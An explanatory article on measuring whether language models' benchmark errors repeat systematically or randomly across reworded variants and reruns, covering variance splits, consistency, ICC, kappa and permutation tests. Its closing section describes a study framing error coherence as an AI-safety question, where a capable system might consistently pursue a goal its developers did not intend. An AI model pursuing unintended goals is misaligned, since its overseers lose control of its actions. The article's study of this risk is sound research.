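# Do a Model's Errors Repeat? Measuring Whether Failures Are Systematic or Random Across Variants of One Test Item

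## What it means for an error to repeat

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to measure what AI models can do. Usually the model answers each question once, in one wording, and researchers report the percentage it got right. That percentage shows how often the model fails but not why. The model may lack the ability the question requires, or it may have the ability but fail on one particular phrasing. The failure may also be due to chance, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers distinguish these causes by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the failure recurs.

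### Items, variants, families and runs

An item is one underlying test problem, regardless of wording. A variant is a version of an item, changed in a way that should preserve its difficulty and logic. A family is all of an item's variants, including the original. A run is one sampled answer to one variant. These terms are not standard. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) calls a family a "bucket". *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls an item an "inquiry" and its variants "formulations". Many papers call a run a "rollout" or a "sample".

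*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this plan from tasks that most people find easy. Each item is a family of four prompts, a seed and three variants, and each model is given every prompt six times. The 136 families make 544 prompts and 3,264 runs per model. In one family, about coloured lettering in pictures, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. The variants, each with its own picture, ask for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, of every vowel in a phrase, and of the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard.

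The results for one such family fit in a table with a row for each of the four variants, a column for each of the six runs, and "right" or "wrong" in each cell. If every cell in a row is wrong, that suggests a problem with that variant. If all 24 cells are wrong, that suggests a problem with the item. Wrong answers scattered across the table look like chance.

### Three models with the same score

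Take three invented models, each tested on families of four wordings with six runs per wording.

| Model | Runs right out of six, by wording | Score | Fails again on a new run of the same wording | Fails again on another wording of the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 0 in every family | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 4, 5, 4, 5 in every family | 75% | about 28% | about 24% |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6 in three families out of four; 0, 0, 0, 0 in the fourth | 75% | 100% | 100% |

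Model A fails on one wording per family, Model B fails at random in each run, and Model C lacks an ability that a quarter of the items require. An ordinary benchmark draws a single cell from each family's table. If the wordings were chosen without regard to the model, all three models have an expected score of 75%, and adding more items makes that estimate more precise without distinguishing the models.

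The last two columns give the chance of a second failure after a first one, treating the counts as true success rates. For Model B, that chance stays close to its overall error rate of 25% whatever changes, so knowing that it failed once is almost no help in predicting whether it will fail again. The difference also matters for users. If four people ask the same question once each, using the four different wordings, all four get a right answer 0% of the time from Model A, 31% of the time from Model B, and 75% of the time from Model C.

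Srikanth and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with three hypothetical models at 80% accuracy, and real models come close to this case. Faghih and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Averaged over wordings, their success rates were within 0.1 points of each other. LLaMA-3 led by 10.0 points when a model had to succeed on all five wordings of a question, but trailed by 9.3 points when one success in five was enough.

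Each invented model also needs a different fix. Asking Model B each question five times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy from 75% to about 88%, if the questions have two possible answers. This doesn't help Model A, which fails every time on one wording, but taking the majority answer across the four wordings raises its accuracy to 100%. Neither vote helps Model C, which needs to be trained further, given an outside tool, or replaced.

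Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, showed that on two-answer questions, voting over repeated answers favours whichever answer the model gives more often. Voting therefore helps on items where the model is right more than half the time and hurts on the rest. Liu's five example populations of items all start at 75% accuracy. As the number of votes increases, accuracy holds steady in one, falls quickly in another and changes direction in two more.

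*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) studies models that grade other models' work. On the fifth of grading decisions where a single call was usually wrong, going from one vote to nine cut correctness from 10.5% to zero. It had to reach zero because the researchers picked those decisions using the same nine calls, but Liu's rule does predict a drop. Better selection among reruns can also help only when at least one rerun is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each, and where the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time.

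### Systematic with respect to what?

An error is systematic with respect to some source of variation if it recurs when that source changes, and random if it appears in some cases but not others. Calling a model's errors "systematic" is therefore incomplete without saying what varied. Model A's errors are systematic across runs but random across wordings. Model C's errors are systematic across both runs and wordings but random across items.

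In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models stood in for individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, so its errors were systematic across runs, and the paper rightly concludes that more runs could not remove them. The reruns give no evidence about whether the errors would repeat if the prompt were worded differently.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split model error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the inconsistent part. They drew at least 30 answers per question, and on multiple-choice tests they also put a different random set of worked examples in the prompt each time. An error that depended on which examples appeared therefore counted as variance. If they had kept one set of examples throughout, the same error would have repeated and counted as bias.

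*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) defines a pure rerun as one in which the prompt, the data and the provider's settings all stay fixed, and cites earlier work in which outputs still varied under settings that were supposed to be deterministic. Faghih and colleagues found that even when the model always took its most probable next word, repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Any comparison of two wordings includes some of this noise, so it needs reruns of a single wording as a baseline. In one such comparison, two runs of Qwen-3 8B disagreed 6.6% of the time on the same wording and 17.2% on different wordings.

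Real models show both patterns. Kelly and colleagues asked how often a model succeeds on all of 16 runs, four for each prompt in a family. On average across 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six of six runs, and half from prompts it sometimes got right. Results on one of their spatial-reasoning families closely resemble Model A's. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failures in 108 runs, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three prompts combined.

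### Three kinds of variant

What a repeated failure means depends on what the variant changed. The mildest change is a rewording that keeps the meaning and therefore the correct answer. It is meant to separate trouble with the language from trouble with the problem itself. Srikanth and colleagues give the analogy of a child who gets a word problem about 7 + 7 wrong. The child may have misread the story or may not know how to add.

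Their own standard lets a rewording change the meaning somewhat, as long as it keeps the correct answer, contradicts nothing in the context and fits the situation described. In an item about whether a man at a shop counter is smiling, "The man got a discount" may become a sentence about saving 10% with a coupon. But in an item about skateboarders, they rejected a change from adjusting wheels to waxing boards. Some researchers also separate layout from phrasing, as *Auditing the Audit* (2026) does with changes to letter case, spacing and the order of the answer choices.

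Other variants keep the task but replace its content, such as the names, numbers, pictures or documents. The colour questions in Humanity's First Exam are of this kind. The correct answer usually changes as a by-product, but the skill tested should stay the same. A model that passes the original but fails such a variant may have memorised the original, or the new content may be harder, as 17 × 23 is harder to compute than 10 × 20. Kelly and colleagues checked for this and found that seeds and variants differed by at most 4.5 points in run-to-run reliability among the top 12 models. However, they kept a variant only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it, so their families are not a random sample of the ways to pose a task.

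Finally, some edits are meant to change the correct answer, to test whether the model's answer changes with it. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) contains probability questions with an added sentence that replaces one of the stated probabilities. The researchers made the same replacement in a short program that solves the question, and ran it to get the new answer. A model that repeats its old answer is wrong here, which reverses the usual reading of consistency. Such an edit can also add a reasoning step. The variant may then be harder than the original, although variants are supposed to keep the same difficulty, and a drop in accuracy may reflect the extra step.

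### Faulty variants and wrong answer keys

Suppose a model answers everything correctly, but the answer key for one of the four variants is wrong. The model scores 6, 6, 6, 0 on that family, the same as Model A. If the item is ambiguous and every variant shares the ambiguity, the model can score 0, 0, 0, 0, like Model C. In both cases, more runs make the false pattern look more reliable.

Such faults are common. After checking that people could solve the seeds, Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left, and they then discarded 115 of those for ambiguity, grading problems, unfaithful variants or wrong keys. Machine-written paraphrases vary widely in quality. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) reports a hand check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models, in which 96% of one model's paraphrases kept the original meaning, compared with 78% and 62% for the other two. Even a low fault rate can affect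 many families. If each variant independently has a 3% chance of being invalid, about 22% of families with eight variants will contain at least one invalid variant.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, warn that such "meaning drift" can be mistaken for inconsistency in the model. They discarded near-copies of the original, used one language model to check that each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and used another to check that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the outcome on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

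Another check looks for variants where several models agree with one another but disagree with the key. *FormInv* (2026) applies it to 129 groups of a published mathematics benchmark and flags four mislabelled paraphrases. But models also share real mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same wrong option on ten of 15 science questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected from each model's general preferences among the options. Agreement against the key therefore justifies rereading an item before deciding whether to delete it.

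The fault can also lie in the grading. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the average accuracy of five models on a set of science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.14 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scoring program looked for the correct letter at the start of the response or of its last line, but the models had put the letter in the middle of a sentence. When the researchers had each model finish its existing response with a single letter, the average rose to 0.81. The low scores had already suggested a problem, because every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

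Refusals and cut-off responses need a separate count for similar reasons. They made up about 5% of failed runs in Humanity's First Exam, but counting them as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4% on the measure that requires all 16 runs to succeed.

### Wrong again, or the same wrong answer again

Two wrong answers to the same item can be identical or different. Ding analysed tests in which 53 people each drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On several graduate-level science questions, everyone who ran the question got the same wrong option all 50 times. On competition mathematics, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the models' confident errors were often scattered across different numbers.

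Answer collapse occurs when every variant of an item draws the same wrong answer. It suggests a definite misconception or an error in the answer key, whereas scattered wrong answers are consistent with a model that has no working method. The distinction also affects voting on questions with more than two options. A right answer that comes up 40% of the time wins the vote if three wrong answers come up 20% each, but loses if a single wrong answer takes the other 60%.

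A repeated wrong answer is stronger evidence of a systematic error when there were more answers to choose from. Two random wrong choices on a four-option question match a third of the time, whereas two random wrong integers between 0 and 999 almost never match. Researchers also need to state whether "the same answer" means the same content or the same position in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer kept the same content across the different orders on only 35% of them, and the larger GPT-4.1's did on 56%, so some of what looked like a settled belief was a preference for a position in the list.

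## How to measure whether failures repeat more than chance predicts

Some failures repeat by chance. If a model randomly misses every question 25% of the time, it will miss both of two wordings of an item about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). To show that errors are systematic, researchers must find more repeats than that and then work out where the extra repeats come from. Most measures for this depend on how much of the variation in a model's correctness lies between items and how much lies within them.

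### Splitting the variance in correctness

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the variance of a single score is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the model's overall accuracy. Models A, B and C are all 75% accurate, so each has a total variance of 0.1875.

The law of total variance divides that total among its sources. For scores that fall into groups, the total variance equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance inside the groups. If the groups are families and θ is a family's accuracy, then

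μ(1 − μ) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]

where E means an average over families. Var(θ) is the variance between items, which is large when a model does well on some items and badly on others. E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance that remains inside families. The same law divides this remainder again, with variants as the groups. If p is the chance that a run of one variant is right, then

E[θ(1 − θ)] = average variance of p between the variants of an item + average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of a variant

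Model A gets three wordings right every time and the fourth wrong every time. Each family's accuracy is 0.75, so there is no variance between items. The four values of p are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their squared distances from 0.75 are 0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once, which average 0.1875. Reruns never change the outcome, so there is no variance between runs. The table gives the results for all three models, again treating the counts out of six runs as true success rates.

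| Model | Between items | Between variants of an item | Between runs of a variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| B | 0 | 0.0069 | 0.1806 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |

Published papers differ in what they decompose and how. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses two levels: "data variance" between questions, and "prediction variance" between a model's answers to one question. Wang counts prompt formatting as a source of prediction noise, which puts wording and sampling in the same category. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) uses three levels: what the user wants, how the user phrases it, and the uncertainty that neither explains. Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error, rather than the variance in its correctness, into bias and variance, so a model that fails every question has high bias even though its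 correctness doesn't vary at any level.

Some researchers write separate paraphrases for each item, while others apply the same few prompt templates to every item, which statisticians call a crossed design. In a crossed design, the variance between variants can have two sources, because Model A could be failing on the same template throughout or on a different template for each item. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates these with a statistical model that has separate terms for the item, the prompt, the combination of item and prompt, and the difference between repeated calls.

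This distinction greatly affects how far to trust an average score. Messing's formula divides the item variance by the number of items, the prompt variance by the number of prompts, the combined variance by items times prompts, and the run variance by items times prompts times runs. Suppose Model A answers 100 items in four templates. If each item has its own bad wording, the wording variance contributes a standard error of about 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.1875/400). If one template is bad for every item, and the four templates are a sample from the many that people might use, the contribution is about 22 points (the square root of 0.1875/4), and adding items does not reduce it.

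For the same reason, a percentage of variance means little unless the reader knows which variance it refers to. On MMLU, Messing found that all the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score, in which most of the noise from individual questions has cancelled out. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than half of the variance of single answers on the same benchmark to changes in the prompt. It also used rougher changes, including typos and split words, and a different set of models, so the two percentages don't contradict each other.

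### Why the split needs both variants and reruns

If each item is tested with several runs of a single wording, Model A looks like Model C, because that wording either always succeeds or always fails and all the variance appears to lie between items. Model A looks like Model B if each item is tested with several wordings run once each. Both get some wordings of an item right and others wrong, and a single run does not show whether a wrong answer would recur.

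One run per variant is enough to estimate θ(1 − θ), but not to separate the variation due to wording from the variation due to random sampling. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question once and defined a brittleness score as the within-item share of the variance. They acknowledge that their prompt component is an upper bound on the effect of the prompt, because it also includes any randomness in the model's sampling. Models A and B would both score 100%, although wording explains all of A's inconsistency and about 4% of B's.

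Switching off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero is only a partial solution. The model then always takes its most probable next word, which Messing points out hides its uncertainty without removing it. On two-answer questions, Model B gives the right answer to each wording between 67% and 83% of the time. If it always gave its more probable answer, it would score 100% and the data would show none of these errors.

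In principle, two runs per variant are enough to estimate how much variance comes from runs, wording and items. Half the rate at which two runs of the same variant disagree in correctness estimates the run variance. The same calculation for answers to two variants of one item estimates the run and wording variance together, and for answers to two different items it estimates the total. In Model B, reruns of one wording disagree about 36% of the time and answers to different items disagree 37.5% of the time, so nearly all of its variance lies between runs.

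### Paraphrastic consistency and the intraclass correlation

Srikanth and colleagues summarise the within-family variance as a probability. Their paraphrastic consistency, P, is the chance that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two wordings of an item. In a family with accuracy θ, two wordings are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaging over families and simplifying gives

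P = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

P therefore falls by two points for every point of within-family variance. It equals 1 when each family's answers are all correct or all wrong, as in Model C. It is lowest when every family has the same accuracy, because all of the variance is then within families. In that case P equals 1 − 2μ(1 − μ), which is 0.50 at 50% accuracy, 0.625 at 75%, 0.82 at 90% and 0.98 at 99%.

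Raw consistency is misleading for comparing models of different accuracy because its minimum depends on accuracy. A consistency of 0.82 is the minimum for a model that is right 90% of the time, but well above the minimum for one that is right half the time. High consistency also doesn't indicate ability. In Srikanth and colleagues' tests, a simple model that used only counts of words and short phrases reached 100% consistency on one dataset with 52% accuracy.

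Rescaling solves the comparison problem. The distance from P to 1 is 2E[θ(1 − θ)], and the distance from the floor to 1 is 2μ(1 − μ). Their ratio is the share of the variance that lies inside families, which Srikanth and colleagues call the proportion of variance attributable to paraphrasing. One minus that share is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = Var(θ) / μ(1 − μ) = (P − floor) / (1 − floor)

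The ICC is the correlation between the correctness of two answers drawn from the same family. It is 0 if family membership does not help predict correctness and 1 if each family is all right or all wrong. It also determines how much information a set of related answers carries, and therefore how large a test has to be.

An ICC also depends on what varied within the groups. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) computes it from repeated runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web search. Each group contains the runs of one task, all with the same wording. Model A would have an ICC of 1 by that method, but its ICC across wordings is 0.

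Mustahsan and colleagues adopt a scale from medical measurement, on which an ICC of at least 0.75 means good reliability and one below 0.50 means poor. They also advise developers choosing between agents to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. This advice can lead developers to reject a real improvement. Suppose an agent always fails the same 10% of its tasks, and a new version has a 1% chance of failing each task. Accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, but the ICC falls from 1 to 0 because the remaining failures no longer depend on the task. Mustahsan and colleagues do note that a low ICC can mean either that the agent is inconsistent or that the tasks are similar in difficulty.

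### Small families exaggerate consistency

Researchers have to estimate a family's true accuracy from a handful of variants, and putting that estimate into the formula for P makes the model look more consistent than it is. This happens because the formula effectively draws two variants at random and can draw the same one twice. An answer always agrees with itself, and with m variants in a family, 1/m of the draws are repeats of this kind.

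If a model misses every item a quarter of the time at random, its true consistency is 0.625 and its true ICC is 0. With one run per variant, the uncorrected formulas give averages of 0.72 and 0.25 for families of four variants, and 0.67 and 0.125 for families of eight. Srikanth and colleagues had between 7.3 and 8.4 paraphrases per item, depending on the dataset, and computed P from the accuracy of each family, so their values are probably a little high. With eight variants, the correction would lower a reported 0.90 to about 0.89.

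Researchers can correct the bias by comparing only different variants or, equivalently, by multiplying each family's θ(1 − θ) by m/(m − 1). A corrected ICC can be negative. Model A's is −1/3, because exactly one wording in every family fails, so a failure on one wording guarantees success on the others. Small negative values are common by chance when the true ICC is near zero, and rounding them up to zero before averaging brings back some of the bias.

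A similar problem affects repeated runs. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the variance between tasks from each task's raw average score, which still contains some run-to-run noise. Even if tasks had no effect on scores, their formula would give an ICC of about 0.015 with the 64 runs per task that they mostly used, and about 0.11 with the eight runs per task they used for one expensive agent.

Kelly and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing without replacement. To estimate the chance that four runs of a prompt all succeed, they count the ways to choose four successes from the six runs and divide by the number of ways to choose any four runs. A prompt with four successes in six gets 1/15, or about 7%, whereas raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give about 20%. They compute error bars by repeatedly resampling whole families and recalculating the score. Resampling whole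 families preserves any tendency of a family's prompts to succeed or fail together.

### Baselines, the risk ratio and kappa

Another approach is to compare two columns of results, such as those for the original wordings and for one rewording of each, and measure how often they match. The independence baseline is how often they would match by chance. If accuracy is p₁ in one column and p₂ in the other, independent answers are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). At 90% accuracy in both columns, independent answers match 82% of the time but are both wrong only 1% of the time, so an excess over chance is much easier to see in joint failures than in overall agreement.

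The risk ratio is the chance of failing the second variant after failing the first, divided by the chance of failing the second after passing the first. A ratio of 1 means that the first result has no bearing on the second. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the ratio in a test of AI assistants for mortgage lending. It reaches 10.7 for one model, and they conclude that most of the errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation.

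Cohen's kappa, a measure that psychologists devised for agreement between two human raters, uses both kinds of match. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to correctness, in order to find out whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. The same calculation works for one model on two variants. If accuracy is equal in the two columns, the observed agreement is the paraphrastic consistency and the expected agreement is its floor, so kappa equals the ICC.

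Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa more concretely in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If each outcome in the second column is copied from the first with some probability and otherwise drawn independently at the same overall accuracy, kappa equals the probability of copying. Other processes could produce the same kappa.

Kappa can't reach 1 when accuracy differs between the columns. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) show in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that kappa is at most (1 − d)²/(1 + d²) when the accuracies differ by d, or 0.80 for a difference of ten points. The limit is much lower for very accurate models. If a model gets 95% of the original wordings right and 85% of the rewordings, the outcomes can match on at most 90% of items, and 81.5% would match by chance. The highest possible kappa is then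 0.46, even if every item that failed originally fails again.

Klein and colleagues prove that kappa is 0 whenever one column is entirely correct, no matter what the other contains. Kappa therefore can't be used in studies that reword only the items a model originally got right, or only those it got wrong. Measuring whether failures repeat requires a starting set that includes both kinds of items.

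Kappa also needs a lot of data. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2 with 400 items, and it was wider for accuracies near 0% or 100%. In small samples near those extremes, the estimates were too low on average. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to two well-known comparisons of vision models with people, the overall gap between humans and machines remained, but many of the differences between models did not.

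A consistent preference for one answer can also produce a high kappa. Qian and colleagues showed this in simulations of two observers who shared a preference for one of two categories. If a model answers "yes" to everything on a test where half the correct answers are "yes", it gets the same half of the items right in every rewording, so its kappa is 1. If each variant instead reverses the correct answer, the model, still answering "yes" to everything, gets exactly one item in each pair right, so its kappa is −1.

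### A permutation test

When there are few families, a permutation test is often easier to defend than a formula. It estimates how often the observed pattern would arise if failures were unrelated to families. Researchers choose a statistic, such as the number of families in which every variant failed, then shuffle the right and wrong results across families many times. They recompute the statistic after each shuffle and count how often it is at least as large as the observed value.

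The shuffle has to preserve everything except the link under test. If one rewording style is harder than the others, its failures should stay in that style, so each column has to be shuffled separately. The six runs of a variant also have to move together as a block. Shuffling the runs individually would also destroy the agreement between reruns, and a model whose failures merely recur on the same wording would then seem to fail by family.

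Suppose a model answers five items in four wordings each, and its only failures are on one item, which it fails in all four wordings. If researchers shuffle the results separately within each wording, the failures in the second, third and fourth wordings each have a one-in-five chance of landing on the same item as the first. The probability that all four land on one item is therefore (1/5)³, or 0.8%. If they shuffle all 20 results together, the probability is 5 in 4,845, or 0.1%. The first probability is about eight times the second, so the choice of shuffle affects how strong the evidence for repeated failures appears.

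Klein and colleagues use simulation for the same purpose. They use the observed counts to draw plausible true accuracies for the two columns, generate independent results at those accuracies, compute kappa, and repeat. The p-value is the fraction of simulated kappas at least as extreme as the real one. Whichever method they use, a small p-value shows only that failure depends on the item. The model may always fail certain items, or some items may just be harder than others.

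### How guessing produces a high risk ratio

A model could answer every variant of 80% of the items correctly and guess on the other 20%, with a 50% chance of getting each variant right. It would get half of those guesses wrong, which is 10% of all its answers, so its accuracy would be 90%.

The model fails only on items it guesses, so after one failure it has a 50% chance of failing another variant of the same item. Both variants fail for 5% of items (a quarter of the 20% that are guessed), and the first passes while the second fails for another 5%. Since 90% of first variants pass, the chance of failing after a pass is 5/90, or about 5.6%. The risk ratio is 0.50/(5/90) = 9.

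That resembles the value that Toles and colleagues attribute to false beliefs, but this model has no false beliefs. Its failures depend on the item only in that it guesses on some items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) interprets correlation between repeated judgments by AI graders the same way. Once the researchers separate correct responses from incorrect ones, the paper attributes the remaining correlation to an error rate that varies from item to item.

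The risk ratio also depends heavily on how many easy items the test contains. If the model guesses on a fraction s of the items and always gets the others right, the ratio is (2 − s)/s, which is 9 when s is 20% and 39 when s is 5%. If the researchers remove the easy items, the ratio drops to 1, although the model treats the remaining items as before. The ICC also drops, from 0.44 when s is 20% to 0.

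The next table compares the guessing model with three others that have the same 90% accuracy.

| Model | Fails after a failure | Fails after a pass | Risk ratio | Consistency | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always misses the same tenth of items | 100% | 0% | Infinite | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guesses by coin flip on a fifth of items | 50% | 5.6% | 9 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Misses every item a tenth of the time | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
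| Always misses 4.7% of items and misses the rest 5.6% of the time | 50% | 5.6% | 9 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The last model matches the guessing model on every measure, but nearly half of its failures come from items it can never answer correctly. Measures built from pairs of answers cannot distinguish the two models, because they depend only on the average and variance of accuracy across families. The three-level split has the same limitation.

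Larger families do distinguish them. With four variants per item, the share of families at each number of failures is as follows.

| Variants failed out of four | Guesses on a fifth of items | Always misses 4.7%, slips on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 4.7% |

On a benchmark of 136 families, the size of Kelly and colleagues' test, the guessing model would have about 17 families with two or three failures, and the other model would have about two. Researchers with such data should therefore publish the number of failures in each family alongside any single score. They also need to run each variant more than once, because with single runs, a model that guesses afresh each time produces the same counts as a model that reliably fails a random half of the wordings of its hard items.

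### Identical wrong answers need their own baseline

These measures treat all wrong answers the same, so they can't detect answer collapse. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures failure and agreement separately when comparing pairs of models. Joint failure is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. Error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong.

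With two variants of each item, the coin-flip model fails both variants on 5% of items and at least one on 15%, so its joint failure is one third. Its error agreement can range from almost zero, if it picks at random among many numbers, to 100%, if it only ever gives the right answer or one particular wrong answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so agreement is always 100% and provides no information.

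The simplest baseline assumes that models choose wrong answers at random, in which case two wrong answers to a four-option question match one-third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that different models share wrong answers far more often than this baseline predicts. In one case, two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

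However, wrong options are rarely equally attractive. If 80% of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 10% to each of the other two, two independent wrong answers match 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). Ding therefore rejected the flat one-third baseline and permuted the answer labels while keeping each model's overall preferences among the options. This accounts for a model's general tendency to choose, say, option A, but not for some wrong answers being more attractive on a given question.

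*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* sets a separate baseline for each question. The baseline is how often wrong answers to that question match among all models except the two being compared. This is a good test of whether two models share errors that other models don't. For a single model on several variants, the baseline can be too high. If every model has the same misconception, the baseline is 100%, and a perfectly repeatable error counts as no more than chance. A baseline from the model's own preferences is better for showing that its wrong answer is stable, and the question-specific baseline can then show whether the error is peculiar to that model.

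### What each measure can separate

| Measure | What it can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Three-level variance split | Differences between items, between wordings and between runs, given at least two variants and two runs of each | Items a model always fails from items it often fails |
| Paraphrastic consistency | Families with uniform results from families with mixed results, at a given accuracy | Wording from sampling noise, if there is one run per variant; a consistent model from an accurate one |
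| ICC | Failures that depend on the item from failures spread evenly over items, allowing for accuracy | Fixed failures from guessing on hard items; a change in the model from a change in the mix of items |
| Risk ratio | Independent failures from failures concentrated on certain items | False beliefs from guesses; its size also depends on the number of easy items |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond the independence baseline, for two columns of similar accuracy | Low consistency from a difference in accuracy; repeated difficulty from a shared preference for one answer |
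| Permutation test | A real link between families and failures from a coincidence | The possible reasons for the link |
| Count of failures per family | Items that always fail from items that fail about half the time, given four or more variants | Guesses from wordings that reliably fail, without reruns |
| Rate of identical wrong answers | A specific repeated mistake from scattered wrong answers, given a suitable baseline | A misconception from a faulty answer key or a habit of choosing one option |

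## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

Rerunning one prompt shows whether a failure recurs on that prompt, but not whether the wording or the task itself causes it, as Models A and C illustrate.

The number of runs and the temperature both affect how often failures appear to repeat. Three failures in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 63%. That limit falls to 18% for 15 failures in 15 runs, and to about 10% for 30 in 30. Temperature controls how often the model departs from its most probable next word. Suppose the answer is a single word, and at temperature 1 the model gives a certain wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20%. Temperature 0.5 squares those probabilities and rescales them, so the same model gives the wrong answer 94% of the time. The chance of 15 identical wrong answers in a row then rises from 3.5% to 40%.

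### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues used repeated sampling to address a question about AI safety. A capable system might cause harm by consistently pursuing a goal that its developers didn't intend, or by behaving erratically. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, an idea called the hot mess theory. The team treated consistent failure as bias and erratic failure as variance:

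error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

The second formula sums variance and error separately over all questions in a set. A value of 0 means the model's errors never change between samples.

The simplest version writes each multiple-choice answer as a list, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and averages the lists over all samples of a question. Bias² is the squared distance from that average to the correct answer. Variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to that average. If a model picks the right option in 20 of 30 samples and the same wrong option in the other 10, bias² is 0.22, variance is 0.44, and error-incoherence is 0.67. If it picks that wrong option all 30 times, error-incoherence is 0.

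This version simplifies to the chance that rerunning a failed run gives the right answer, plus half the chance that the rerun gives a different wrong answer. A model that guesses evenly among four options therefore scores 0.5, not 1, even though its answers are completely random.

The main results use a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions. When the model gives definite answers, this version is close to the share of samples that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the share that are wrong. In the example with 20 right answers out of 30, it gives about 1 instead of 0.67. Hägele and colleagues found the same trends with both versions, but 0.6 on one doesn't mean the same as 0.6 on the other.

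They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. What changed between samples depended on the experiment.

| Experiment | What changed between samples | What counted as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU | The model's random choices and the worked examples in the prompt: ten sets of examples, three runs each | Distance from the correct option |
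| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | The model's random choices | Unit tests that the repaired code failed |
| Multiple-choice questions about an AI's attitudes to safety | The model's random choices | Distance from the answer labelled as safe |
| The same safety questions without options | The model's random choices | None defined; the researchers measured how widely the answers spread in meaning |
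| Small models trained to imitate an optimisation procedure | The starting position; the model always took its most probable output | Distance from the optimum |

Only the three middle rows repeat a fixed prompt, so only there does the variance measure sampling noise alone.

### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning or, on SWE-bench, by the number of actions it took, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length for every task and model, but at different rates. On SWE-bench, it started lowest and rose most steeply for o3-mini, while for o4-mini it started higher and rose more gradually.

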